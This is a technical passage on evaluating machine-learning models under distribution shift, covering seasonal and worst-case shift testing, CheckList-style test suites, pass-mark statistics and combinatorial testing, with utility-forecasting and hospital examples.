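If a tester had time for only one LargeST-SD test and chose it by distance, they would pick the off-peak hours and miss the Saturdays. Choosing by distance could also mislead someone testing the winter demand model. The formula still holds when temperatures rise from 5 to 15 °C, a distance of 10. But a rise from 18 to 26 °C makes the forecast 210 MW too low, even though the distance is only 8. Temperature bands below and above 20 °C are a better scale because the residents' behaviour changes at that temperature.

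The traffic results come from two models that standardise every window, and distance can be a better guide to error elsewhere. Bishi and colleagues cite a study that found a correlation above 0.60 between Wasserstein distance and loss across separate datasets. In the climate study by Stanley-Clamp and colleagues, errors rose with the distance between seasons. Testers can therefore use distance to choose which periods to examine first, but they have to measure the model's error in each known period before ranking the periods by risk.

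### A loss between two summers

Uka, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *When Multi-Sensor Fusion Fails to Generalize*, describe a shift that severely reduced the performance of classifiers that label a cow as lying or standing. The classifiers use data from a motion-sensing collar, a bolus (a sensor in the cow's stomach that records temperature and activity) and a weather station. The researchers trained them on data from July to September 2024 and tested them on 43 new animals in August 2025. Both datasets were recorded in summer, so this is a year-to-year shift and provides no evidence about seasons.

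The table gives the macro-F1, which averages the F1-scores for lying and standing.

| Test | All sensors | Collar only |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, random split of observations | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 2024, groups of unseen animals | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 2024, each animal left out in turn | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 2025, new animals | 0.49 | 0.54 |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison, because both test on unseen animals and average the scores per animal. With all sensors, the score fell from 0.89 to 0.49. The classifier had relied heavily on bolus activity and the weather. Bolus activity was still its most influential input in 2025, although it no longer helped. Adding bolus data to the collar data lowered the F1-score for lying from 0.52 to 0.14.

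The 2024 data covered only nine days, all before noon. With so few days, a classifier can use the weather to identify a particular morning and predict whatever most of the herd was doing then, which doesn't help a year later. A separate classifier could distinguish the two years almost perfectly using all the inputs (AUC 0.99), but much less well using movement alone (0.69).

The collar's lead of 0.05 in 2025 is small, given that scores varied by more than 0.2 between animals. The published scores for lying and standing also don't average to the macro-F1 for that year, possibly because some animals showed only one posture. Neither problem accounts for a drop of 0.40. But the animals also differed between years, and the researchers note that the two postures were harder to distinguish in the 2025 data, so the drop isn't purely an effect of time. A seasonal test can mislead in the same way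 if the customers, patients or animals in the held-out season differ from those in the training data.

### Season-by-season evaluation in health data

Hospitals see seasonal changes such as influenza every winter. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) presents a Python library for finding such patterns. The library divides records into periods, such as months, and measures how much their distributions differ. It also trains a model on each period and tests it on all the others, producing a table of scores. Given the traffic results, the second function is more useful for a shift rule because it measures loss directly.

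The researchers applied the library to 2.6 million emergency calls in the Valencia region from 2014 to 2025. A plot based only on the wording of the dispatchers' notes separated warm months from cold ones. It also showed a gradual drift over the years and an abrupt change in 2014, when the service altered its protocols and storage system. The prediction scores compare whole years, however, so they don't show whether the seasonal pattern reduced accuracy. Every model scored unusually well on 2020, probably because lockdowns reduced the variety of emergencies.

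For data with seasonal patterns, Fernández-Narro and colleagues recommend sampling all seasons evenly for training, adding calendar inputs where there is a clinical reason for them, and reporting performance separately for each season. If seasonal drops in performance recur after release, they suggest recalibrating the model by season or combining models for different seasons. They did not test whether these steps reduce the drops.

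Scoring each season separately also requires more data. If a hospital divides 1,000 test cases evenly among four seasons, the margin of error for each season at a 5% failure rate is roughly double that of the full set, ±2.7 percentage points instead of ±1.4. The hospital would need 4,000 cases to keep the original precision in every season.

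## Searching a specified family of shifts for the worst case

Developers often know what will change but not by how much. If only one amount is unknown, a tester can try several values, as the thermometer rule does in steps of 0.5 °C. This becomes impossible when many things can change at once, because five values for each of 31 parameters would give nearly 5 × 10²¹ combinations. The developers can instead describe the plausible shifts as a family 𝒫 of distributions and search it for the one that hurts the model most. If ℓ is the model's loss on a single case, they are looking for

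max E_P[ℓ] over all P in 𝒫.

If this worst case is within the tolerated loss, so is every other shift in the family.

### Shifting one mechanism

In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) define such a family by changing one part of the process that produces the data. Their running example is a model that diagnoses a disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the test result. Because another hospital may order tests more or less often, the developer chooses the test order as the variable W that may change, and age and disease status as the variables Z on which it depends. Only P(W|Z) shifts, while the patients and the results that a test would give stay the same.

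The method requires P(W|Z) to have the form of an *exponential family*,

P(W|Z) = g(W) exp(η(Z)ᵀT(W) − h(η(Z))),

where η(Z) contains the parameters, T(W) summarises W, g is a fixed base term and h makes the probabilities add up to 1. The normal distribution has this form. So does any yes-or-no variable, for which T(W) = W and η is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

The developer then adds a shift to the parameters:

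η_δ(Z) = η(Z) + s(Z; δ), with s(Z; 0) = 0.

Setting s = δ changes the log-odds of a test equally for all patients. Setting s = δ₀(1 − Y) + δ₁Y, where Y is 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones, changes the log-odds by δ₀ for healthy patients and δ₁ for sick ones. The family consists of all shifts δ up to a chosen length λ.

Log-odds put rare and common events on a comparable scale. Adding ten percentage points to a probability of 60% is a moderate change, but adding them to 0.01% makes the event a thousand times as likely. Adding 0.4 to the log-odds instead raises 60% to 69% and 0.01% to 0.015%.

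### Approximating the loss from the original data

The developer has no data from the shifted distributions, so Thams and colleagues approximate the loss around δ = 0 with a second-order Taylor expansion:

E_δ[ℓ] ≈ E[ℓ] + δᵀSG¹ + ½ δᵀSG²δ.

SG¹ and SG² are the first and second derivatives of the expected loss with respect to δ. For the simple shift s = δ, they are

SG¹ = E[cov(ℓ, T(W) | Z)] and SG² = E[cov(ℓ, εεᵀ | Z)], with ε = T(W) − E[T(W)|Z].

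Both are averages over the original distribution. SG¹ is large if, among cases with the same Z, the loss tends to be higher when T(W) is higher. The developer needs only the loss, W and Z for each case, not access to the model.

Suppose a forecasting model has an average loss of 6 on hot days, which make up 10% of the data, and 1.333 on other days. The overall average is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1.333 = 1.8. Let W be 1 on hot days and 0 otherwise, with no Z. Then

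SG¹ = 0.1 × 0.9 × (6 − 1.333) = 0.42,
SG² = 0.42 × (1 − 2 × 0.1) = 0.336,

and the approximation is 1.8 + 0.42δ + 0.168δ². The exact loss is 6p + 1.333(1 − p), where p = 1/(1 + 9e^(−δ)) is the new share of hot days.

| δ | Share of hot days | Exact loss | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 23% | 2.42 | 2.39 |
| 2 | 45% | 3.44 | 3.31 |
| 4 | 86% | 5.34 | 6.17 |

At δ = 4 the approximation exceeds 6, which would be impossible even if every day were hot. Thams and colleagues derive a limit on the error that depends on δ² and on how much the second derivative changes between 0 and δ. In this example the limit is 0.06 at δ = 1 and 0.45 at δ = 2, while the actual errors are 0.03 and 0.13.

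The calculation also assumes that future hot days resemble those on record. If they are hotter and the loss on them rises to 9, a 23% share of hot days gives an average loss of 3.11 instead of 2.42.

The exact loss for a single yes-or-no variable takes one line to compute, so it needs no approximation. But with many parameters, the exact loss can have several peaks, and finding the highest is generally very hard. The approximation is quadratic, and standard algorithms can quickly find its maximum over all δ of length up to λ.

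### Why reweighting becomes noisy

Importance weighting can also estimate the loss under each δ, and it works well for the hot days. At δ = 2, each hot day gets a weight of 4.5 and every other day gets 0.61, so 1,000 days still give about as much information as 422 equally weighted ones.

Continuous variables are more difficult. If W has a standard normal distribution and its mean moves by δ, the weight is

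w = exp(δW − δ²/2),

and a few extreme cases soon dominate the average. At δ = 2, the effective size of a sample of 1,000 is only about 18. Thams and colleagues calculate the variance of both estimates for a simple case in which the loss equals W:

Reweighting: [e^(δ²)(1 + 4δ²) − δ²] / n
Approximation: [1 + 5δ² + (15/4)δ⁴] / n

With 1,000 cases and δ = 3, the true value is 3. The standard error is about 17 for reweighting and 0.6 for the approximation.

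Reweighting can work better than the approximation for yes-or-no variables. In a simulation, as the change in the log-odds of a laboratory test grew, the reweighted estimate stayed close to the true loss while the approximation moved away from it.

### A search over images of faces

To check the predicted worst cases, Thams and colleagues needed data from the shifted distributions. They trained a generative model on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and used it to create faces with chosen attributes. They trained a classifier to predict gender from these images. The search could change the frequency of eight attributes, such as baldness and glasses, separately for each combination of the attributes that each one depends on. This gave 31 parameters, which together formed a vector with a maximum length of λ = 2.

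The classifier's original accuracy was 91.2%. The table shows averages over 100 searches, each with a new validation set of 1,000 images.

| | Approximation | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy under the shift it found | 87.4% | 88.9% |
| Accuracy it predicted for that shift | 86.3% | 82.1% |
| Time per search | 0.01 s | 2.14 s |

The approximation found a more damaging shift than reweighting did in 96 of the 100 searches. Reweighting also overestimated the damage from the shifts it found by about seven percentage points. When the researchers used reweighting only to evaluate the shifts the approximation had found, it was as accurate as the approximation. The problem was therefore probably the search, because it tends to select shifts whose loss the noisy estimate exaggerates.

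One typical shift found by the search raised the share of older women who are bald from 4.7% to 10.9% and lowered the share of young women wearing lipstick from 92.4% to 86.8%, among other changes. None of 400 random shifts of the same length reduced accuracy as much, which suggests that the classifier relies on these associations. But the family includes only changes in how often attributes occur together, not changes to the pictures themselves, such as those from a new camera.

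### Finding the worst subpopulation

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, don't require the developer to specify a formula for the shift. The developer names the *immutable* variables Z, whose distribution must stay fixed, and the *mutable* variables W, whose distribution given Z may change. The developer also chooses a size 1 − α, such as half of the data. The method then finds the subpopulation of that size with the highest average loss:

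R = max E[h(W, Z) μ(W, Z)] / (1 − α), subject to E[h(W, Z) | Z] = 1 − α.

Here h is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the degree to which cases with given values of W and Z belong to the subpopulation, and μ is the average loss on those cases. The constraint keeps the distribution of Z the same as in the full data.

In the hot-day example, the worst half of the data contains all the hot days, which make up 20% of that half, and its average loss is 2.27. The worst 43% of the data gives the same loss as δ = 1.

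The researchers' medical example is a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in emergency patients. They used 278,947 patient visits to one hospital, Hospital A, and kept 10,000 patients for the evaluation. They treated test ordering as mutable, and demographics and disease status as immutable. When they instead let all the model's inputs shift, the worst subpopulation had a very different age distribution, so they could have learned little from it about testing policy.

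Hospital B provided a real shift to compare with the prediction. Its patients were similar to Hospital A's, but it ordered the test for 23% of them, compared with 11% at Hospital A. The worst subpopulation containing 39% of Hospital A's patients also had an ordering rate of 23%. The model's accuracy at Hospital B should therefore have been no lower than its estimated accuracy on that subpopulation. The two accuracies were roughly equal, and the accuracy at Hospital B was well within the estimate's 95% confidence interval.

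This evidence is useful but comes from one pair of hospitals. Another hospital could order just as many tests and lose less accuracy, because the estimate is for the most harmful way of reaching that testing rate. Accuracy is also a lenient measure here. Only 2.1% of patients at Hospital A had sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would be about 98% accurate.

The worst subpopulations also show when the model is likely to fail. The correlation between having sepsis and receiving a test was weaker in the smaller ones. Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that the model would do worse in hospitals that test widely instead of selectively, and suggest that developers could use such findings to warn users.

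Evaluating small subpopulations requires a lot of data, and the method may underestimate the worst case if high losses occur only in rare groups. Like other forms of reweighting, this method and the parametric one can only account for events that occur in the data, so developers can't use emergency department records to estimate how a model would perform in intensive care.

### Setting plausible limits

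Thams and colleagues object that a developer can't easily tell what size of subpopulation represents a plausible shift. In their simulated hospital, doctors test 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. If the subpopulation is smaller than 27% of the data, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

With a parametric family, experts can rule out such results by tightening the limits. The model's accuracy was 75% before any shift, and the researchers give three examples of limits:

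| Limits on the shift | Worst case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | The hospital tests all healthy patients and no sick ones | 16% |
| The log-odds for sick patients may change by at most 1 more or less than for healthy ones | The hospital tests nobody | 50% |
| The log-odds change equally for everyone, and the overall testing rate falls by at most 20 percentage points | The hospital tests fewer patients in both groups | 69% |

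The same model's worst-case accuracy ranges from 16% to 69% depending on these limits, so developers should justify the limits as carefully as they would a severity range. Thams and colleagues propose showing experts each worst case along with its loss. A team eager to release its model might then call a shift unrealistic because the loss is high. Experts can avoid this bias by judging the shift before they see the loss.

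### Proving a rule for a whole set of inputs

A search can miss a harmful shift, especially if it relies on an approximation. *Verification* instead tries to prove that no input in a given set breaks a rule. For the larger town's linear model, simple algebra can prove that a thermometer error of up to 2 °C never changes the forecast by more than 40 MW. Verifying neural networks requires specialised software, and changes such as fog in a photograph have no simple formula.

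Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, let a generative model supply the missing formula. They train a generator G to turn an image x into altered versions, with a list of numbers z controlling the alteration. The set of altered images is

S(x) = {G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ},

where μ(x) and σ(x) are networks that set the centre and scale of the alterations for each image. If y is the correct label for x and C is the classifier, the rule is

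x′ ∈ S(x) ⇒ C(x′) = y.

The software joins the generator and classifier into one network and searches for a z within the limit that changes the label. To make the search manageable, it replaces some of the network's curved functions with straight lines that enclose them. The simplified network allows every output the real one can produce, and more, so if it contains no violation, the rule holds. If it does contain one, the software checks whether it also occurs in the real network. If not, the software tightens the lines around that point and searches again.

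The researchers tested small networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images the software could certify with a limit of 20 minutes per image.

| Images and shift | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, shear (slanting) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
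| Photographs, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The classifier doesn't necessarily fail on images the software didn't certify, since the software may have run out of time. But proofs can reveal differences between classifiers that sampling misses. Two models that classify digits had similar accuracy on generated images with shear, 78.7% and 79.5%. At δ = 0.1, the software certified 37.0% of correctly classified images for one and 73.8% for the other.

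A proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. Wu and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, under favourable training conditions, a real altered image is likely to be close to one of these, but the classifier could still misclassify the real image. The limit δ is also on the generator's internal scale, which varies between images, so it doesn't correspond to a fixed angle of shear. The rule requires the label to stay the same, so it suits measurement changes better than changes in the process. The researchers want people to inspect the generated images and any violations, since the generator, rather than the classifier, can cause a violation.

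Applications are still small. For example, *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes a benchmark of this kind, which again applies shear to handwritten digits.

Some evidence suggests that generated images can reproduce the effects of real shifts. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) compares simulated changes of scanner and of patients' recorded sex with real data from the other scanner or group. In one comparison, the simulation correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall for 83% of the combinations of model and shift. Its estimates were also closer to the real changes than estimates from conventional stress tests. These tests used samples rather than proofs, and a generator that gets the direction wrong in 17% of cases would be a weak basis for a formal guarantee.

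### When the real change is outside the family

Thams and colleagues warn that worst-case evaluation can create false confidence. If the specified family of shifts leaves out an important real change, the reported worst case may be far too optimistic.

The invented streaming service from earlier shows how a search can miss a serious failure. Its model predicts that every user with no recorded activity will cancel, and its F1-score is 0.43 when 10% of users are inactive. A developer who worries about falling engagement could search all shares of inactive users from 10% to 55%. The F1-score rises throughout that range and reaches 0.56, so the worst case the search finds is no shift. But if a table join fails for half of all users, the share without recorded activity also reaches 55%, and the F1-score falls to 0.20. A better search algorithm would not find this failure, because the family contains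 only changes in behaviour.

A developer could respond by broadening the family. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026) searches for the most harmful distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the original data. The developer doesn't have to specify a mechanism, and as Subbaswamy and colleagues note, sets based on this distance can include values that don't appear in the data. The paper uses the distance limit to keep shifts realistic, but a plausible change and an implausible one can be equally far from the original data. Distance also did not predict loss in the traffic study by Bishi and colleagues.

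By contrast, *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) restricts the worst case to mechanisms that the user expects to change. It also allows limits on how much they change, based on knowledge of which amounts are plausible. The paper applies this restriction to learning rather than to testing a finished model, but both depend on the same judgement about what can change.

Even when the family includes the shift that occurs, the training data may not determine how that shift affects the loss. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) studies cases in which several models of the underlying process fit the training data equally well but imply different losses under a shift. It uses the worst loss across all of these models, given an assumed limit on the strength of the effects.

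The utility could use the same idea for its first summer. Suppose the developers believe that demand rises by 5 to 25 MW per degree above 20 °C, from a minimum of 600 MW. At 30 °C, demand would be between 650 and 850 MW. The model forecasts 400 MW, so its error would be between 250 and 450 MW. The developers should compare the worst case, 450 MW, with their tolerated loss. If demand turned out to rise by 30 MW per degree, the error would be 500 MW, which is outside the range they tested.

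## Combining the rules into a test suite and judging what it covers

Developers who have written several shift rules can combine them into a test suite, a set of tests that they run together and repeat for every new version of the model. The work has six steps:

1. List the rules and check that a single model could satisfy all of them.
2. Generate shifted data over the full severity range of each rule.
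3. Confirm that the expected answers are still correct.
4. Fix the severities that count, the error measure and the pass marks.
5. Run the model.
6. Score each rule and, if necessary, combine the scores.

The first step matters because two sensible rules can conflict. In the larger town, demand in the colder months changes by 20 MW per degree, and one rule requires the forecast to change by the same amount. Suppose another rule allows two degrees of thermometer drift to move the forecast by at most 30 MW. A model that receives only one thermometer reading can't satisfy both, because if it follows the first rule, two degrees of drift move its forecast by 40 MW. If the utility installs a second thermometer and averages the two readings, two degrees of drift in one thermometer move the forecast by only 20 MW.

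In the third step, people inspect a sample of the generated cases. The AutoMT study found that more than half of its edited traffic scenes failed automated checks, mostly because the requested change wasn't visible. If reviewers look at 100 random cases and find no wrong answers, up to about 3% of all the cases could still have wrong answers, at 95% confidence. That is a lot if a model can fail at most 5% of cases and still pass. Developers can also use the inspection to lower the maximum severity of a change, for example if reviewers can't read the most heavily blurred digits.

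Developers should complete the fourth step before they see any results, because small choices can decide whether a model passes. At two degrees of drift, the larger town's model had a degradation ratio of 2.8 in mean squared error and 1.7 in root mean squared error. Averaged over all offsets up to two degrees, the ratio in mean squared error was 1.6. If the rule only requires that the ratio not exceed 2, a team that wants to release the model can choose either of the two measures that pass.

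A suite also becomes less informative when developers repeatedly adjust the model to the cases it failed. They can keep some of the original hours out of the suite and generate new tests from them before the release.

### CheckList's grid

An orderly way to look for missing tests comes from CheckList, a method for language models that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) present in *Beyond Accuracy*. Testers fill in a grid. The rows are capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation, the order of events and robustness to typing errors. The columns are three types of test:

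- A *minimum functionality test* uses simple cases with known answers. A model that rates sentiment should call "I didn't love the food" negative.
- An *invariance test* alters an input in a way that should leave the prediction unchanged, such as replacing one city with another.
- A *directional expectation test* alters an input in a way that should move the prediction in a known direction, if at all. Adding "You are lame" to a message shouldn't make its sentiment more positive.

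The last two are metamorphic relations, so they work without correct answers. They also allow a small tolerance. An invariance test, for example, counts a failure only if the predicted class changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1. Part of the grid for a commercial model from Google looked like this, with the share of cases that failed:

| Capability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
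|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0% | 16.2% | 34.6% |
| Names of people and places | 0.0% | 20.8% | No test |
| Negation | 76.4% | No test | No test |

The model made no errors on simple sentences with names, but about a fifth of its predictions changed when the testers replaced one place name with another. A tester who filled in only the first column would have missed this.

Even simple tests can have wrong expected answers. The paper's table gives "negative" as the expected answer for "Do I think that airline was exceptional? Yes." Two of the five models failed this test in less than 4% of cases, so the mistake is probably in the table, not the test.

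Developers can use the same grid for expected shifts:

| Shift | Known answers | No change | Known direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer drift | Metered demand for winter hours with altered readings | The forecast moves by at most 30 MW | |
| Summer | Metered demand from past summers | | Above 20 °C, the forecast rises with the temperature |
| Missing readings | Metered demand for hours with deleted readings | The forecast stays close to the one with full readings | The stated margin of error doesn't shrink |

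The test in the summer row's last column needs no summer records. The winter model fails it immediately, because its forecast falls by 100 MW when the temperature rises from 25 to 30 °C. But the test assumes that heat raises demand, which was false for the metered homes in Erbil.

### The CheckList user study

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether CheckList helps people find faults. They recruited 18 people with at least intermediate experience in language processing, eight from industry and ten from academia, and split them into three groups of six. Everyone had two hours, including instructions, to test a model that decides whether two Quora questions are duplicates. The first group got no further guidance, the second got a list of capabilities with short descriptions, and the third also got CheckList's templates and a tool that suggests words for the gaps. Because time was short, all three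 groups wrote only minimum functionality tests. The table shows averages per person.

| | No guidance | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Participants with the list and templates wrote more than twice as many tests as those without guidance and found almost three times as many bugs. The list alone accounted for most of the additional bugs. This suggests that a short list of common shifts and sensor faults might help developers more than better software for simulating them, but the study covered one language task and had only six people per group. Participants also rated how serious their own bugs were, although a rater who had written no tests reached nearly the same totals.

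In a separate session of about five hours, the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial sentiment model thought of roughly 30 tests and had time to run about 20. They found many bugs they hadn't known about, even though they had already tested the model extensively. The session had no comparison group, and the researchers helped the team write the code.

### How combined scores change the ranking

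Once the suite has run, each rule has its own score. Suppose a score of 1 means no loss under the shift and 0 means a complete failure, and two models have these results:

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.6 |

Model A wins by the mean, and Model B wins by the product and the minimum. Windmann and colleagues' 2025 score for forecasting models uses the product, so it would rank Model B higher.

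The mean suits a developer whose losses from errors add up over time, provided that each rule's weight reflects how often its conditions occur. If the conditions of rule 3 hold in 5% of hours, Model A has a weighted mean of 0.87 and is clearly the better choice. But if a wrong forecast during those hours could cause a blackout, the minimum is more appropriate.

An unweighted mean also depends on how finely the developers divide their rules. Suppose they split rule 3, which covers thermometer faults, into separate rules for an offset, a gain and a slow ramp. If Model A scores 0.2 on each, its mean over the five rules falls to 0.48 and Model B now has the higher mean, although neither model has changed. The product also changes when a rule is split, but the minimum stays at 0.2.

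To decide whether to release a model, developers can set a separate pass mark for each rule instead of combining the scores. If every pass mark is 0.5, Model A fails rule 3, and its good scores on the other rules can't make up for that.

### How many cases a pass mark needs

If 5% of 200 independent test cases fail, the 95% margin of error is about three percentage points. The true failure rate could plausibly be from 2% to 8%, so an observed rate of 5% is weak evidence that a model meets a limit of 5%.

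A stricter test requires 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below the limit. With 200 cases, the model may fail at most four. A model with a true failure rate of 3%, comfortably within the limit, would pass only about 28% of the time. With 1,000 cases, up to 38 failures are allowed, and the same model would pass about 94% of the time.

These figures assume independent cases, and forecasting tests often use overlapping time windows. If the tester takes m windows from each week and the failures within a week have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of cases is

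n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If a test uses 200 windows, ten from each of 20 weeks, and windows from the same week have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 36. The margin of error is then about seven points, instead of the three it would be if the windows were independent. Choosing windows from more weeks helps more than adding windows from the same weeks. Cases generated from a template have the same weakness, since 198 sentences with one grammatical pattern test little more than that pattern.

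Running many tests also produces false alarms. Suppose a suite has eight rules at two severities each, and every test has a 5% chance of rejecting a sound model. If the 16 results were independent, the chance of at least one false rejection would be 56%. The tester can repeat a failed test once on fresh cases, as long as the plan allowed for this before the first run.

### Faults that occur together

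Testing one shift at a time can miss failures that appear only when two shifts coincide. But if each of eight rules can be off, moderate or strong, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations to test. Software testers have long reduced such numbers with *pairwise testing*, which only requires the tests to include every combination of settings for each pair of factors.

The following table does this for four rules, where 0 means off, 1 means moderate and 2 means strong. Any two columns contain all nine pairs of settings, so the suite needs nine tests instead of the 81 required to run every combination.

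| Test | Thermometer drift | Missing readings | Clock error | Heatwave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Eight rules give 28 pairs of rules and 252 pairs of settings. Each test covers 28 of the pairs of settings, so covering them all takes at least nine tests. The smallest number that works is 13, according to *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019).

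The case for testing pairs comes from conventional software. *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2016) summarises studies in which one or two parameters caused most failures, and three or more caused progressively fewer. NIST, the US standards agency that carried out this research, warns that testing pairs is not enough because many failures occur only when more than two conditions combine. In several studies, testing all combinations of four to six parameters found every fault that exhaustive testing found. With eight rules at three settings each, covering all four-way combinations would take at least 81 tests, and covering all six-way combinations at least 729.

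Unlike such software, a learned model can have errors that add up or cancel. In the larger town, two degrees of drift lower the forecast by 40 MW and raise the mean squared error from 900 to 2500. Suppose a humidity sensor fault also lowers the forecast by 40 MW. With both faults, the mean squared error is 900 + 80² = 7300, which is 8.1 times the original, compared with 2.8 times for either fault alone. But if the humidity fault raises the forecast by 40 MW, the two faults cancel and the model passes a test that contains both.

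In a suite of 13 tests, a typical test has about five of the eight shifts active. One shift can therefore mask the effects of another, and a failure is hard to trace to its cause. Developers should run the 16 single-shift tests first, then use the 13 combined tests to look for unexpected failures. They should also leave out impossible combinations and add likely ones by hand, especially combinations of shifts that share a cause. During the Texas winter storm of 2021, for instance, record demand and sensor outages occurred together.

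Reducing the number of combinations isn't always necessary. A small forecasting model may be able to process all 6,561 quickly. Testing fewer combinations saves more when each test requires edited images, a slow simulation or people to check the answers.

### How much developers foresee

The test suite covers only the shifts that someone has listed. Evidence on how much developers foresee comes mainly from research on monitoring. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 data scientists, engineers and business staff from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Participants described real incidents, including how they noticed a problem and traced its cause, and the researchers coded the transcripts.

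In five of the seven groups, participants found it easy to detect a change in the data but hard to tell a technical failure from a harmless shift. One participant said of the team's metrics, "Tricky thing is, they naturally go up or down." Teams used two main methods to find the cause. Some compared subgroups, because a national holiday, for example, should affect sales in one country and not in others. One team saw predictions change in every subgroup, with different symptoms in each, and took this as an early sign of an internal fault. The cause turned out to be an outage in a system that supplied the model. Other teams asked business analysts, who knew about marketing campaigns and supply problems.

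Someone in the company often knows about a campaign or seasonal pattern that the model's developers have not written down. The teams had no systematic way to record such events. Five groups also relied mainly on staff judgement to decide what counts as a correct output. One team wanted to turn staff knowledge into test scenarios, but it is difficult to collect that knowledge and decide which scenarios to write down, and covering every possible case isn't feasible.

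The focus groups also suggest that developers should write rules for data integrity first. In six of the seven groups, participants described data integrity problems, such as tables that had not updated or contained wrong values. One team noticed only after a few months that a filter in its pipeline was excluding a quarter of its data. Developers who consider only seasonality and sensor drift would miss these faults.

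Researchers have proposed more formal ways to record expected events. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies that use information from outside the model to monitor it. Of these, 21 describe the properties of expected events, such as how a product launch will change the data, and six collect written scenarios, usually from experts. No participant in the focus groups used scenario models in production, either written ones or probabilistic ones like Expert Monitoring.

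The review gives an example in which one change in the data has three possible causes. Suppose an online shop's model predicts which customers will leave, and recorded page visits by younger users suddenly drop. The shop may be running a campaign aimed at older customers, in which case the engineers can wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger users behave, in which case the model would need retraining. Or someone may have changed the format of a table, and the engineers would have to repair the pipeline. Developers who list all three causes in advance can test the model under each, and a holiday or campaign calendar later helps them recognise which has occurred.

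Neither study measured what share of real failures the developers had foreseen. The focus groups relied on participants' reports and did not check dashboards or incident records. A company could estimate its own share by reviewing a year of incidents and counting those that a rule covered, those that someone outside the model's team had expected, and those that nobody had expected.

### Rare cases that cause great harm

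*Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) raises a different objection to tests against a chosen distribution. Such tests estimate how likely the model is to make an error. They count each case equally, so common cases dominate the result even when the shifted distribution matches the intended use. The 1% of cases that a 99% accurate system gets wrong may include the most dangerous ones. The usual score also treats all errors alike, although a self-driving car does less harm by misclassifying a can on the street than by misclassifying a pedestrian.

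Suppose that in 1,000 scenes, Model C makes ten errors, all involving cans, and Model D makes five, four involving cans and one involving a pedestrian. Model D has half the error rate, but if the developers judge the pedestrian error to be 1,000 times as harmful as an error with a can, its total harm is 1,004, compared with 10 for Model C.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues recommend that developers write tests for specific corner cases, rank them by the harm a failure would cause, and consider how failures affect different groups of people. They draw on established practice in software engineering and report no experiment of their own.

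Shift rules can help developers test for rare but dangerous situations. If a situation occurs once in 10,000 hours, a random sample of 1,000 hours has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Developers can instead write a rule with that situation as its condition, generate hundreds of cases from it and set a separate, stricter pass mark, so that the situation's rarity no longer reduces its weight in the decision.

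Rules can't show that the list of situations is complete. Ribeiro and colleagues make a similar point about their simple fairness tests. The commercial models passed, which showed only that they weren't unfair enough to fail. The session at Microsoft also produced capabilities to test that the researchers hadn't listed, such as recognising a complaint in "There was no AC", where the disappointment depends on what the customer expected.

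Developers can roughly estimate how many shifts they have missed by having two teams write lists independently. Suppose one team lists 12 shifts, the other lists 10, and six appear on both. The second team found half of the first team's shifts. If its 10 shifts are also half of all the relevant ones, there are about 20 in total, and the teams have named 16 of them. The true number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to think of the obvious shifts and overlook the same unusual ones.

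Publishing the list lets others look for gaps. Rostamzadeh and colleagues suggest extending *model cards*, short documents that describe a model and its evaluation, to include the results of these tests and an account of how the developers chose the tests.

### Shifts that nobody wrote down

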